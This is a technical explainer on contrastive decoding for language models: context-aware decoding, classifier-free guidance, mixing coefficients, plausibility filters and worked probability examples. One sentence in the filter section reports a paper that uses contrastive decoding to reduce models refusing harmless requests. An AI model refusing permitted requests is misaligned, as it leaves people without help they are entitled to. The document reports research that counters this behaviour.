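# Contrastive decoding for language models: subtracting a weakened context's predictions, and the effects on factuality and reasoning

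## How a language model picks its next token, and what contrastive decoding changes

Contrastive decoding generates text from a language model by comparing two predictions before choosing each word. One prediction comes from the model given the user's full input. The other comes from the same model with part of that input removed, or from a smaller, weaker model. The method boosts words that are more likely under the first prediction than the second. It needs no training, so anyone who can read a finished model's raw scores can apply it. Since 2015, researchers have tried using it to reduce dull replies, toxic language, repetition, bad reasoning and the neglect of supplied documents. In their survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count it as one of three modern families of decoding methods, alongside methods that steer the choice with an outside scoring function and methods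 that draft several words at once for speed.

### From scores to a word

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each step, it takes the text so far as input and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

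Suppose a model is asked "How many World Cups has Argentina won?" and can choose from only three tokens, with made-up logits of 2 for "Two", 1 for "Three" and 0 for "Four". The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits equal the logarithms of the probabilities plus a constant that all tokens share (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), so adding 5 to every logit would change nothing. The difference between two tokens' logits is their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The logit for "Two" is 1 higher than the logit for "Three", so "Two" is about 2.7 times as likely. Contrastive decoding is much easier to follow in log-odds than in probabilities, because subtracting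 one set of logits from another also subtracts the log-odds.

The model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a decoding method selects one token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Two". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce "Two" about two times in three. With either method, the chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

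Greedy decoding tends to fall into loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely. Sampling occasionally picks an absurd token. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the implausible tail of the vocabulary holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly include at least one token from it, and the rest of the text has to continue from that token. Most systems that sample therefore cut off the tail first. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 95%.

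Temperature, the other common control, is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Two" to 87% and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%, but "Two" remains the most probable token at every temperature. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, only how widely the decoder explores it. Cutting off the tail doesn't reorder the candidates either. If the wrong answer is the most probable one, these controls can only raise the chance that the decoder happens to sample the right one.

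A wrong answer can easily be the most probable one. High probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it, because training rewards a model for predicting its training text and doesn't check whether that text is true.

### A passage against a memory

In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) give what has become the standard example of the problem. They gave LLaMA, a language model Meta released in 2023, a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When they asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered "Two".

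Until 2022 that was the right answer, and Shi and colleagues put the error down partly to outdated training data. On their account two sources of knowledge compete whenever a model answers a question about a document. One is the passage in the prompt. The other is the prior: what the model would answer from memory, had nobody shown it the passage. (The sentence in the document lists three years and leaves the counting to the reader, so a slip in counting could in principle produce the same mistake. A single wrong answer doesn't settle which it was.)

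Anyone can measure the prior by deleting the passage, asking the question again, and looking at the next-token probabilities. Contrastive decoding against a missing passage depends entirely on this measurement.

The answer "Three" is both faithful and factual here, but these are different standards. Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied text, whether or not the text is right, and factuality is agreement with the world. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), placing the Eiffel Tower in London is a failure of factuality, and adding a claim to a summary that the original passage doesn't support is a failure of faithfulness. That benchmark calls both failures hallucinations, whereas another, *HalluLens* (2025), uses the word only for text that conflicts with the user's input or the training data, and treats factuality separately. A model can reproduce its sources perfectly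 and still be wrong because the facts have since changed.

The World Cup example was nearly such a case. Argentina reached the final again in July 2026 but lost to Spain in extra time (FIFA, 2026). Had Argentina won, "Three" would still be the answer faithful to the old document, but the true answer would be "Four".

Which standard should apply depends on what the user wants. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful but wrong if the user asks who holds the office today, and right if the user asks who held it according to the document. No decoding rule can determine which standard applies from the probabilities alone, and a rule that pushes answers towards the passage will do so even when the passage is out of date.

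### Two passes and a subtraction

To generate one token, contrastive decoding runs the model twice, first on the complete prompt and the text generated so far (the full-context pass), then on a weakened version of that input (the reference pass). In the World Cup example, the input to the reference pass is the question and the partial answer, without the document. Both passes assign a logit to every token in the same vocabulary, so each token has one logit from each pass.

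The decoder then subtracts each token's weakened-context logit from its full-context logit. The difference measures how much the document raised or lowered that token relative to the other tokens. The decoder multiplies this difference by a mixing coefficient and adds the result to the full-context logit; the next section gives the formula. It then picks a token from the adjusted scores, greedily or by sampling, appends it to the inputs of both passes, and repeats the process.

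The invented numbers from earlier show how this can change an answer. With the document in the context, "Two" led "Three" by 1 in log-odds. Suppose that without the document it leads by 2.5. The document has then moved the model 1.5 towards "Three", which isn't enough to change the answer. Contrastive decoding moves it further in the same direction. Applying the full shift of 1.5 again turns the lead of 1 into a deficit of 0.5, so greedy decoding picks "Three". Applying half the shift reduces the lead to 0.25, and the answer is still "Two".

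The method therefore assumes that the evidence in the document affects the model's logits, but by too little. If the document didn't change the logits at all, there would be no difference to amplify, and the answer would stay the same.

Contrastive decoding also doesn't check whether the evidence is accurate. Huang points out that if a passage contains a wrong date, the token that depends most on the passage may be that date. The contrast then raises that date's probability, which makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less factual.

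### Where the idea came from

The subtraction is older than the large models that people now use it on. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to stop chatbots from saying "I don't know" so often. They had trained a network on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles, and its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", well ahead of "Twenty-five". Stock phrases like this are likely after almost any message. To penalize replies that would fit anywhere, they scored each reply by its log-probability given the message, minus a multiple of its log-probability with no message at all. This rewards the mutual information between message and reply, meaning how much knowing one helps predict the other.

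It worked, but it also made some replies ungrammatical, a problem the method has had ever since. A prediction made without the message gives high probability to stock phrases, but also to ordinary grammatical English, so subtracting it penalises both. Li, Galley and colleagues avoided this by applying the penalty only to the first few words of each reply. On film dialogue, the number of distinct word pairs per hundred generated words then rose from 1.4 to 6.6.

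*Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021; cited in later work as Malkin et al.) applied the subtraction to general-purpose language models to remove their excessive reliance on the most recent words. Its reference pass was the same model reading only the last few words of the text. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, chats for a moment, and then has to give her name again. With the whole conversation in view, the model ranked "Alex" first at 1.9% and "Natasha" second at 1.7%. With only the last few words, it ranked "Natasha" 3,358th, so nearly all of the 1.7% had come from the earlier part of the conversation. Contrasting the two runs raised "Natasha" to 20.5%, far ahead of every other candidate.

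They also suggested why a model might underuse distant text. Training scores a model on every word in a sequence, including early words with almost nothing before them, so the same parameters have to handle both short and long contexts. Larger models seemed to manage this better. On a test of predicting the final word of a passage, the best penalty strength fell from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3 model.

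Earlier the same year, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used a different model as the reference instead of a shorter context. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on online comments that people had labelled toxic and another on comments that no one had labelled toxic. The toxic copy, or "anti-expert", was the reference because they wanted to remove toxicity. They took the clean copy's logits minus the toxic copy's and added the result to the logits of an ordinary GPT-2. Over 25 continuations of a harmless prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic dropped from 52% to 13%. They also tried leaving out the clean copy and contrasting the ordinary model directly with the toxic one, which is the same arithmetic that context-aware decoding later used. This reduced the chance of a toxic continuation to 19%, but the text was noticeably less fluent.

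The name "contrastive decoding" comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*. They called the large model the expert and a small one from the same family the amateur, and used the amateur as the reference. In one pairing the expert had 13 billion parameters and the amateur 125 million. They wanted to reduce repetition and drifting off topic, on the theory that large models share these faults with small ones and that small ones have them worse. In their illustration, the expert gives higher probabilities to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", words the text has already used, than to the correct continuation, "1961", which gets only 10%. The contrast scores "1961" well above the repeated words. Li, Holtzman and colleagues also showed that the reference can be weakened by shortening the expert's own context instead of using a smaller model, which gives the 2015 method.

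Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi and colleagues proposed for the World Cup problem, uses a reference pass in which the same model is given the question without the document. Contrasting the two passes is meant to remove the model's prior. They note that image generators already used the same arithmetic to contrast a prediction made with the user's description against one made without it.

CAD subtracts the model's prior knowledge, which is often correct. The other methods subtract mostly unwanted output, such as stock replies, toxic comments and a small model's repetitions. Subtracting the prior makes sense when the passage deserves more trust than the model's memory. The case for doing so is much weaker when there is no passage or the passage is bad.

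Researchers soon extended the expert and amateur version from storytelling to problem solving, where they usually combine it with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before the final answer, often by showing it worked examples that do so. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight such examples in each prompt. When they deleted the written steps from the examples for a set of school mathematics problems, the contrast no longer gave any consistent improvement. They suspected that without the steps the problems were too hard even for the expert, so the two models differed too little for the subtraction to help.

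## The subtraction rule and its mixing coefficient

Written as a formula, the rule for context-aware decoding is

adjusted logit = full logit + α × (full logit − reference logit)

The mixing coefficient α is a number that the user chooses before generation starts. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summarising news articles and 1 for tasks in which the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. Collecting the two full-logit terms gives the form that most papers print:

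adjusted logit = (1 + α) × full logit − α × reference logit

The softmax of these logits gives the new probabilities. O'Brien and Lewis use the same formula with a small model as the reference and call the coefficient β.

### The rule in terms of probabilities

Many papers write the rule as a multiplication of probabilities instead, which comes to the same thing. Write F for the probability that the full-context pass gives a token, and R for the probability that the reference pass gives it. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that all tokens share, so

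full logit = log F + A and reference logit = log R + B

where A and B are the constants of the two passes. Putting these into the rule gives

adjusted logit = (1 + α) log F − α log R + [(1 + α)A − αB]

The bracket has the same value for every token, so it doesn't affect the softmax and drops out. Taking exponentials of the rest gives

new probability ∝ F^(1+α) / R^α = F × (F / R)^α

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the decoder still has to divide by the total over the vocabulary to make the probabilities add up to 1. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out this proof for CAD in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. A programmer can subtract either logits or log-probabilities and get the same text.

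The logarithm of F / R is the pointwise mutual information between the passage and the token, given the question and the answer so far. It is positive if the passage makes the token more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the passage makes no difference. In logarithms, the rule adds α times the pointwise mutual information to log F.

### A wrong answer that the subtraction repairs

This example reuses the World Cup question with new invented numbers and a third candidate. With the passage, "two" has a probability of 0.50, "three" 0.40 and "several" 0.10. Without it, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The right answer is "three", but greedy decoding picks "two".

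The ratios F / R are 0.625 for "two", 4 for "three" and 1 for "several". At α = 1 the decoder multiplies each full-context probability by its ratio, which gives 0.3125, 1.6 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 2.0125, gives "three" a probability of about 0.80. At α = 0.5 the decoder multiplies by the square roots of the ratios, and "three" gets about 0.62 after normalization. The passage didn't change the probability of "several", but at α = 1 that probability still falls from 0.10 to 0.05 because it is divided by 2.0125.

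The top answer flips well before α reaches 0.5. With the passage, "two" leads "three" by log(0.50/0.40), or 0.22 in log-odds. Without the passage, it leads by log(0.80/0.10), or 2.08. The passage therefore cuts the lead by 1.86, and each unit of α cuts it by another 1.86. The remaining lead of 0.22 falls to zero at α = 0.22/1.86, or about 0.12.

The same division works for any pair of tokens. They swap places when α equals the lead that remains with the passage, divided by the amount by which the passage reduced that lead. In the earlier version of this example, the passage cut the lead from 2.5 to 1, so the answer flips at α = 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The less the passage reduces the lead, the larger α must be to change the answer.

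### A right answer that it breaks

Now suppose the right answer to a question is the year "1960", and the model knows it. Without a passage in the prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "1960", 0.02 to "not" and 0.08 to everything else. With a passage, it assigns 0.60 to "1960", 0.30 to "not" (the first word of "not provided in the passage") and 0.10 to everything else. Greedy decoding gives the right answer.

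Without a passage in the prompt, a model would hardly ever begin its answer with "not provided", because the phrase means that the year is missing from a passage. Adding almost any passage makes the phrase more likely, even if the passage contains the answer. The ratio F / R is therefore 15 for "not", compared with 0.67 for "1960".

The lead of "1960" over "not" is 3.81 in log-odds without the passage and 0.69 with it. The passage has cut it by 3.11, so the answer flips to the wrong one at α = 0.69/3.11, or about 0.22. At α = 1, "not" has about 0.90. Both of the settings that Shi and colleagues used would turn this right answer into a refusal. (The plausibility filter, a safeguard that the next section describes, wouldn't catch it, because "not" starts out half as likely as the top token.)

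These are the probabilities in both examples as α rises, treating "the rest" as a single token:

| α | "two" (wrong) | "three" (right) | "several" | "1960" (right) | "not" (wrong) | the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
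| 2 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.99 | under 0.01 |

In both examples in the table, the passage shrinks the leading token's lead but doesn't eliminate it, and the subtraction then puts another token ahead. The results differ only because the leading token was wrong in the first example and right in the second.

### Large coefficients, and the difference from temperature

At α = 0, the reference drops out and the rule is ordinary decoding. As α grows, the full-context probability F matters less and the ratio F / R matters more. In the limit, all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio, however low its F. O'Brien and Lewis point out that this limit is the original contrastive decoding of Li and colleagues, which scores tokens by log(F / R) alone.

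Between these extremes, the logarithm of each token's score (before the final division) is a straight line in α with slope log(F / R). So as α rises, each new top token has a higher F / R than the one it replaces, and a token that loses the top place never regains it. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, the one with the steepest line may well be absurd, so Li and colleagues filter the candidates first, as do O'Brien and Lewis. CAD as Shi and colleagues define it has no such filter.

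Raising α often makes the output more concentrated, as lowering the temperature does, but it can also change which of two tokens is more probable. Temperature multiplies the log-odds of every pair of tokens by the same factor, which preserves their order, while the contrast adds a different amount to each pair. The two have the same effect only if the reference log-odds of every pair are the same multiple of the full-context log-odds. The simplest case is a reference pass that gives every token the same probability. That multiple is then zero, and the rule multiplies the full-context log-odds by 1 + α, which at α = 1 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5.

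The factor (1 + α) in front of the full logits keeps α from also acting as a temperature control. With it, the logits are unchanged wherever the two passes agree. If the rule were simply the full logits minus α times the reference logits, agreement would scale the original logits by 1 − α, which at α = 0.5 is the same as doubling the temperature. O'Brien and Lewis included the factor to prevent this.

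Huang compares contrastive decoders with a more general score, a log F − b log R, with separate weights a and b. In CAD the weights are 1 + α and α, so they always differ by 1. In the original contrastive decoding both weights are 1, so when the two passes agree at a step, every remaining candidate gets the same score.

*Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) states that the contrast concentrates the output only when the reference is less confident than the full-context pass. This is a good guide when both passes have the same top token and the contrast leaves it on top. It fails in the World Cup example, where the reference is more confident, with 0.80 on its top token against 0.50 for the full-context pass. As α rises from 0, the top probability dips to about 0.45, where "two" and "three" tie, then climbs to 0.80 at α = 1, with the other word on top.

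### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators used this formula before CAD did. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time to make an image, using a neural network to predict the noise at each step. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) ran the network twice per step, once with a label describing the wanted image and once without, and combined the two noise predictions with weights of 1 + w and −w, where w corresponds to α. They wanted a substitute for low temperature, which gives better but less varied pictures in other image generators. Direct attempts to lower the temperature of diffusion models had produced blurry pictures.

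The "classifier" in the name refers to an earlier technique, in which a separate network estimated how well the unfinished image matched the label, and this estimate steered the next step. Ho and Salimans replaced the network with Bayes' rule. The probability of an image given the label, divided by its probability without the label, is proportional to the probability of the label given the image, so the two predictions together act as a classifier. For text, F / R measures how strongly a token indicates that the model had read the passage. For example, an answer that begins with "three" makes it more likely that the model had read about the 2022 final.

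Ho and Salimans had to train their network to work without a label, by blanking the label out in some of the training examples. Language models don't need this step, as Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out, because they can already continue a text with or without a given opening. Sanchez and colleagues start from the reference prediction and move γ times the distance to the full-context one:

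adjusted logit = reference logit + γ × (full logit − reference logit)

Multiplying this out gives the CAD rule with γ = 1 + α. The two scales are easy to confuse, because γ = 1 means ordinary decoding while α = 1 adds the full contrast once. Their usual setting of γ = 1.5 is equivalent to α = 0.5. At that setting, the smallest LLaMA model (7 billion parameters) went from 73.6% to 81.3% on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Their reference pass on such tests dropped the whole prompt except its last token, whereas CAD keeps the question and drops only the passage. They also allow a "negative prompt", which replaces the missing text with other text that the output should move away from.

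The Bayesian reading is exact only if the prediction without a passage equals the average of the predictions over all the passages that might have been there, and real models needn't meet this condition. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about image generators, where nothing forces a trained model's unlabelled prediction to be the right mixture of its labelled ones. The "1960" example probably breaks the assumption badly. Many passages don't contain the answer to a given question, so a true average over passages would give the word "not" a probability much higher than 0.02. The ratio of 15 therefore mixes the effect of having any passage at all with the effect of this particular passage, and only the latter is evidence about the answer.

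For a single token the rule is exact, because the decoder can add up the scores of the whole vocabulary and divide by the total, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes. Sanchez and colleagues derive the same formula for whole texts, with F and R standing for the probabilities of the complete output. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Progress by Pieces* for image generators that produce a picture token by token. Going from single tokens to whole outputs isn't valid in general, because the total depends on the tokens already chosen.

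Sampling token by token can give different probabilities from applying the formula to the whole text. Suppose an answer begins with "Yes" or "It", and both passes give each of these 0.5. "Yes" ends the answer. After "It", the full-context pass gives "did" and "didn't" 0.5 each, while the reference pass gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With α = 1, a token-by-token decoder picks "Yes" half the time because both passes give the first words the same probabilities. The whole-text formula gives "Yes" only 26%, because the complete answer "It didn't" is five times as likely with the passage as without it. The decoder misses this difference because it chooses the first word using only the probabilities for that word. *Cola2* (2026) correctly warns that reweighting each token doesn't guarantee the same reweighting of the complete text.

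Image generation has a version of the same problem. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) showed that two standard ways of running a guided diffusion model produce different distributions of images, and that neither matches the distribution in the formula. Guidance remains popular for diffusion models, and according to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), it is also standard in generators that build images from tokens. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that guidance is not widely used for language models.

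### Interpolation and extrapolation

Jiang and colleagues put ordinary decoding, CAD and answering from memory on a single scale. They define a family of distributions with one exponent, τ:

new probability ∝ R^(1−τ) × F^τ

At τ = 0 this is the prior, the prediction without the passage, and at τ = 1 it is the ordinary prediction with the passage. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the prediction with the passage, away from the prior. CAD sets τ = 1 + α, so any positive α extrapolates.

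Jiang and colleagues prove that interpolation and extrapolation each solve an optimisation problem that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence of q from p is the average, weighted by q's probabilities, of the logarithm of q's probability over p's for each token. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. In the World Cup example, the divergence of the full-context prediction from the prior is 0.32, and that of the prior from the full-context prediction is 0.24.

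The interpolation problem is to find the distribution closest to the prior among those within a fixed divergence, ε, of the full-context prediction. The solution always belongs to the family with τ between 0 and 1, and each ε corresponds to one τ. If ε is 0, the solution must match the full-context prediction, so τ = 1. In the World Cup example, raising ε to 0.24 lets the solution match the prior, so τ = 0. For any pair of tokens, the solution's log-odds stay between those of the two passes. This half of the result builds on older mathematics. *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020) credits Grosse and colleagues with observing that each point on the same path minimises a weighted sum of the divergences from its two ends.

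In the extrapolation problem, the prior term changes sign. The task is to minimise the divergence from the full-context prediction minus η times the divergence from the prior, where 0 ≤ η < 1, so a distribution scores better the further it is from the prior. The solution is the member of the family with τ = 1/(1 − η). In CAD, α = 0.5 corresponds to η = 1/3 and α = 1 to η = 1/2. As η approaches 1, τ grows without bound. At η = 1, the best solution puts all the probability on the token with the highest F / R, which is the limit that O'Brien and Lewis described.

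Jiang and colleagues take the two theorems as mathematical grounds for using this family. The theorems do give every value of α a precise meaning. But rewarding distance from the prior makes sense only if the prior is wrong, and the objective in the extrapolation problem rewards it either way.

### The reversal point

The family makes it easy to see which answers a given coefficient will change. When one token's probability is divided by another's, the total over the vocabulary cancels. That leaves

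log-odds at τ = (1 − τ) × log-odds without the passage + τ × log-odds with the passage

This is a straight line in τ. Unless the passage leaves the log-odds of the pair unchanged, the line crosses zero exactly once, at

τ* = log-odds without the passage / (log-odds without the passage − log-odds with the passage)

Jiang and colleagues call this the reversal threshold, because the two tokens swap places there. For "three" and "two" it is −2.08/(−2.08 + 0.22), or 1.12. For "1960" and "not" it is 3.81/(3.81 − 0.69), or 1.22. Each threshold is 1 more than the α at which the same pair flipped earlier (0.12 and 0.22).

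Comparing the right token with its strongest wrong competitor gives six cases:

| Ahead without the passage | Ahead with the passage | Reversal point τ* | Greedy choice as α rises from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | between 0 and 1 | stays right |
| right | wrong | between 0 and 1 | stays wrong |
| wrong | wrong, by less | above 1 | turns right at α = τ* − 1 |
| right | right, by less | above 1 | turns wrong at α = τ* − 1 |
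| right | right, by at least as much | none above 0 | stays right |
| wrong | wrong, by at least as much | none above 0 | stays wrong |

Jiang and colleagues analyse three states, which they call correction (the first row), resistance (the second row) and agreement (the fourth and fifth rows). They leave out the third row, the World Cup example, although it is the problem CAD was meant to solve.

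In the correction state as Jiang and colleagues define it, greedy decoding with the passage already picks the right token at τ = 1, and subtraction can only widen that token's lead. They nevertheless conclude that correction requires extrapolation, which doesn't follow from their definition. Their scores on questions with a wrong prior and a correct passage peak at a τ of about 1. Under greedy decoding, subtraction repairs a wrong choice only in the third row, where the reversal point lies above 1. Subtraction helps a little more with sampling, because widening the right token's lead makes the decoder draw a wrong one less often.

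For cases of agreement, they show that the right answer is safe for every τ from 0 to 1, and say that any reversal beyond that "lies far in the extrapolation regime". But the algebra implies only that a reversal requires τ above 1. In the "1960" example, it happens at τ = 1.22, which is within the range people use.

In both the third and fourth rows, the same token leads in both passes and the passage has reduced its lead, so the decoder treats them the same way. Any α flips every pair with a reversal point between 1 and 1 + α, so the change in accuracy depends on how many of those pairs had the wrong token in front. An α of 0.15 happens to get both of this section's examples right because it lies between 0.12 and 0.22, the values at which they flip. But the earlier version of the World Cup example doesn't flip until α reaches 0.67, and any α that large also turns "1960" into "not provided".

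## What subtraction distorts, and how a candidate filter helps

The examples so far had two or three sensible candidates. In a real vocabulary, nearly every token is wrong at any given step, and one token ends the answer. The subtraction changes every token's score, so it can promote an absurd token, penalise an answer for being obvious, or make an answer run on or stop too soon. A simple filter removes the absurd tokens but helps much less with the other two problems.

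### Unlikely tokens

Suppose a stray token has a probability of 0.001 with the passage and 0.000001 without it. Its ratio F / R is 1,000, so at α = 1 it scores 0.001 × 1,000, or 1.0. The three candidates in the World Cup example score about 2 in total at that setting, so a decoder that samples would pick the stray token about a third of the time. Greedy decoding would still pick "three", which scores 1.6, but once α rises above about 1.09, it would pick the stray token instead.

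Ratios between tiny probabilities are mostly noise. A model predicts text almost equally well whether it gives a token a probability of one in a million or one in a hundred thousand, but the subtraction treats the gap as a tenfold preference.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the expert should have written "1961" but gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The logarithm of the ratio was 10.6, far above the value for any sensible word. Their rule ranks tokens by this ratio alone, so "NetMessage" would have been chosen. The CAD formula gives some protection because it multiplies the ratio by the full-context probability. "NetMessage" would score only about 0.0001 at α = 1, but about 4 at α = 2.

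Li and colleagues addressed this with a plausibility filter. Before applying the contrast, the decoder discards every token whose full-context probability is below m times that of the top token. They set m to 0.1, which is still the usual value. In the World Cup example, the top token has a probability of 0.50, so the cut-off is 0.05. The filter therefore keeps "two", "three" and "several" and discards the stray token.

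O'Brien and Lewis write the same filter in logits. A token stays if

full logit ≥ top full logit + log m

For m = 0.1, log m is −2.3, so the filter removes any token whose logit is more than 2.3 below the highest logit. The decoder sets the removed tokens' adjusted logits to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.

The cut-off is a tenth of the top token's probability, so the filter is stricter when the model is more confident. If the top token has a probability of 5%, tokens with as little as 0.5% pass. If it has more than 91%, the other tokens share less than 9%, so only the top token passes and the contrast can't change the choice.

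Li and colleagues also needed this second effect. Their tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both the expert and the amateur give "orn" a probability of about 99%. The ratio of the two probabilities is almost exactly 1, so choosing tokens by ratio alone would favor some bad continuation with a higher ratio. *CWCD* (2026), a method for writing reports on chest X-rays, similarly uses the filter to protect the ordinary grammar that a model can predict without the X-ray.

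Removing the filter ruined Li and colleagues' output. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated texts resemble human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, rose from about 18 to about 200,000. Their rule ranks by the ratio alone, so these results probably overstate how much the lack of a filter harms CAD's output.

CAD as published has no candidate filter. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding when the passage contradicted the model's memory and nucleus sampling with a 90% threshold for summaries, in both cases after the subtraction. Nucleus sampling at that stage would keep the stray token in the example above. The token has 33% after the subtraction, behind "three" with 53%, so reaching 90% takes both of them plus "two". To remove the stray token, a filter has to use the full-context probabilities from before the subtraction.

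The exact threshold often matters little. O'Brien and Lewis found their results fairly insensitive to it as long as α was below 1, and *LoopCD* (2026) still uses 0.1 for its contrastive baselines. But some tasks need a lower threshold. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) uses contrastive decoding to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The useful tokens in this task are often unlikely, because the model's most likely response is a refusal, so the paper sets its threshold, m, to 0.01. Higher values led to more refusals, while 0 often produced ungrammatical text.

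The filter also limits what the contrast can repair. With m = 0.1, no value of α can reverse a lead of more than 2.3 in log-odds. If the passage had raised "three" only to 0.04 while "two" had 0.90, the filter would have removed the right answer. *Self-Aug* (2025), a method for models that take images as input, argues that a fixed threshold is least reliable when the model is unsure. It uses a threshold that loosens as the probabilities spread out.

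(The filter also changes sampled text without any subtraction. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that a stricter threshold alone makes sampling more like greedy decoding. Later sections discuss how much of the reported gains this explains.)

### Obvious answers

The filter removes only tokens that are unlikely in the full-context pass, so a wrong answer can easily pass. In the "1960" example, the wrong token "not" passes because it starts out half as likely as the right one. A threshold above 0.5 would remove it, but would also remove the right answer in the first version of the World Cup example, where "Three" was only 37% as likely as "Two".

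The probabilities in the "1960" example were invented, but Lee, Park and Lim (2026) document the mistake itself in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what year the US hockey team won the Olympics and supplied a passage that named 1960 and 1980. Ordinary sampling produced "1960" and CAD produced "not provided". When they asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, sampling gave the actress, Rashida Jones, and CAD gave the character's full name, Zooey Rice. They note that the contrast doesn't boost an answer the model already knows. Across six models, CAD with α = 1 gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that sampling had answered correctly from ordinary passages.

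The same thing happens when the reference is a small model. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this "obvious blindness" and propose an explanation.

Take one token and plot its logit in models of different sizes from the same family, with the logarithm of the size along the bottom. Suppose the points lie on a straight line. The expert's logit minus the amateur's is then the rise between their two sizes. Adding α times that rise to the expert's logit continues the line past the expert, by α times the distance between the two models. The adjusted logit is therefore the one that a larger, hypothetical model would give:

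hypothetical size = expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^α

For example, Chang and colleagues paired a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family with a 70-million-parameter one, about 99 times smaller. The formula gives a hypothetical model of about 69 billion parameters when α = 0.5 and about 680 billion when α = 1.

If the line were straight, contrastive decoding would produce a huge model's predictions with little more computation than running the expert. The theory also fits some earlier findings. Li and colleagues, and O'Brien and Lewis, got better results with much smaller amateurs, which put the two points that define the line farther apart. Both also took the amateur from the expert's own model family. An amateur with different training data would differ from the expert in more than size, and the subtraction would exaggerate those differences too.

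The theorem doesn't cover everything called contrastive decoding. Chang and colleagues' rule gives the amateur a temperature T = 1 + 1/α, and they require T > 1. Li and colleagues used T = 1 and T = 0.5. At T = 1 the hypothetical model would be infinitely large, and below 1 the theorem doesn't apply.

The weak point is the straight line. In Chang and colleagues' illustration, the clues in a question point clearly to "Bees". Both models give that answer a high probability, but only the expert gives much to "Invertebrates", a vaguer answer that is partly wrong because many invertebrates can't fly. Some invented numbers show what the subtraction does:

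| | Amateur | Expert | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bees" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| "Invertebrates" | 0.002 | 0.10 | 5.00 |

Both answers gain about 0.1 in probability from the small model to the large one, but in logarithms the step from 0.002 to 0.10 is much larger than the step from 0.60 to 0.70. The subtraction extrapolates these logarithmic steps, so "Invertebrates" takes the lead at an α of about 0.52. The filter doesn't help here either, because "Invertebrates" has a probability of 0.10 and the cut-off is 0.07.

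Chang and colleagues' alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the line with a curve that levels off. They fit it to the token's probability instead of its logit, and use the models between the amateur and the expert as extra points:

probability at log-size s = p∞ + a × e^(−b(s − d))

Here p∞ is the probability that an infinitely large model would give, and a, b and d set the curve's height, steepness and starting point. The curve is flat until s reaches d. If a token's probability rises with size, the curve is fitted to 1 minus the probability. On this scale "Bees" and "Invertebrates" have made similar gains, so "Bees" can stay ahead.

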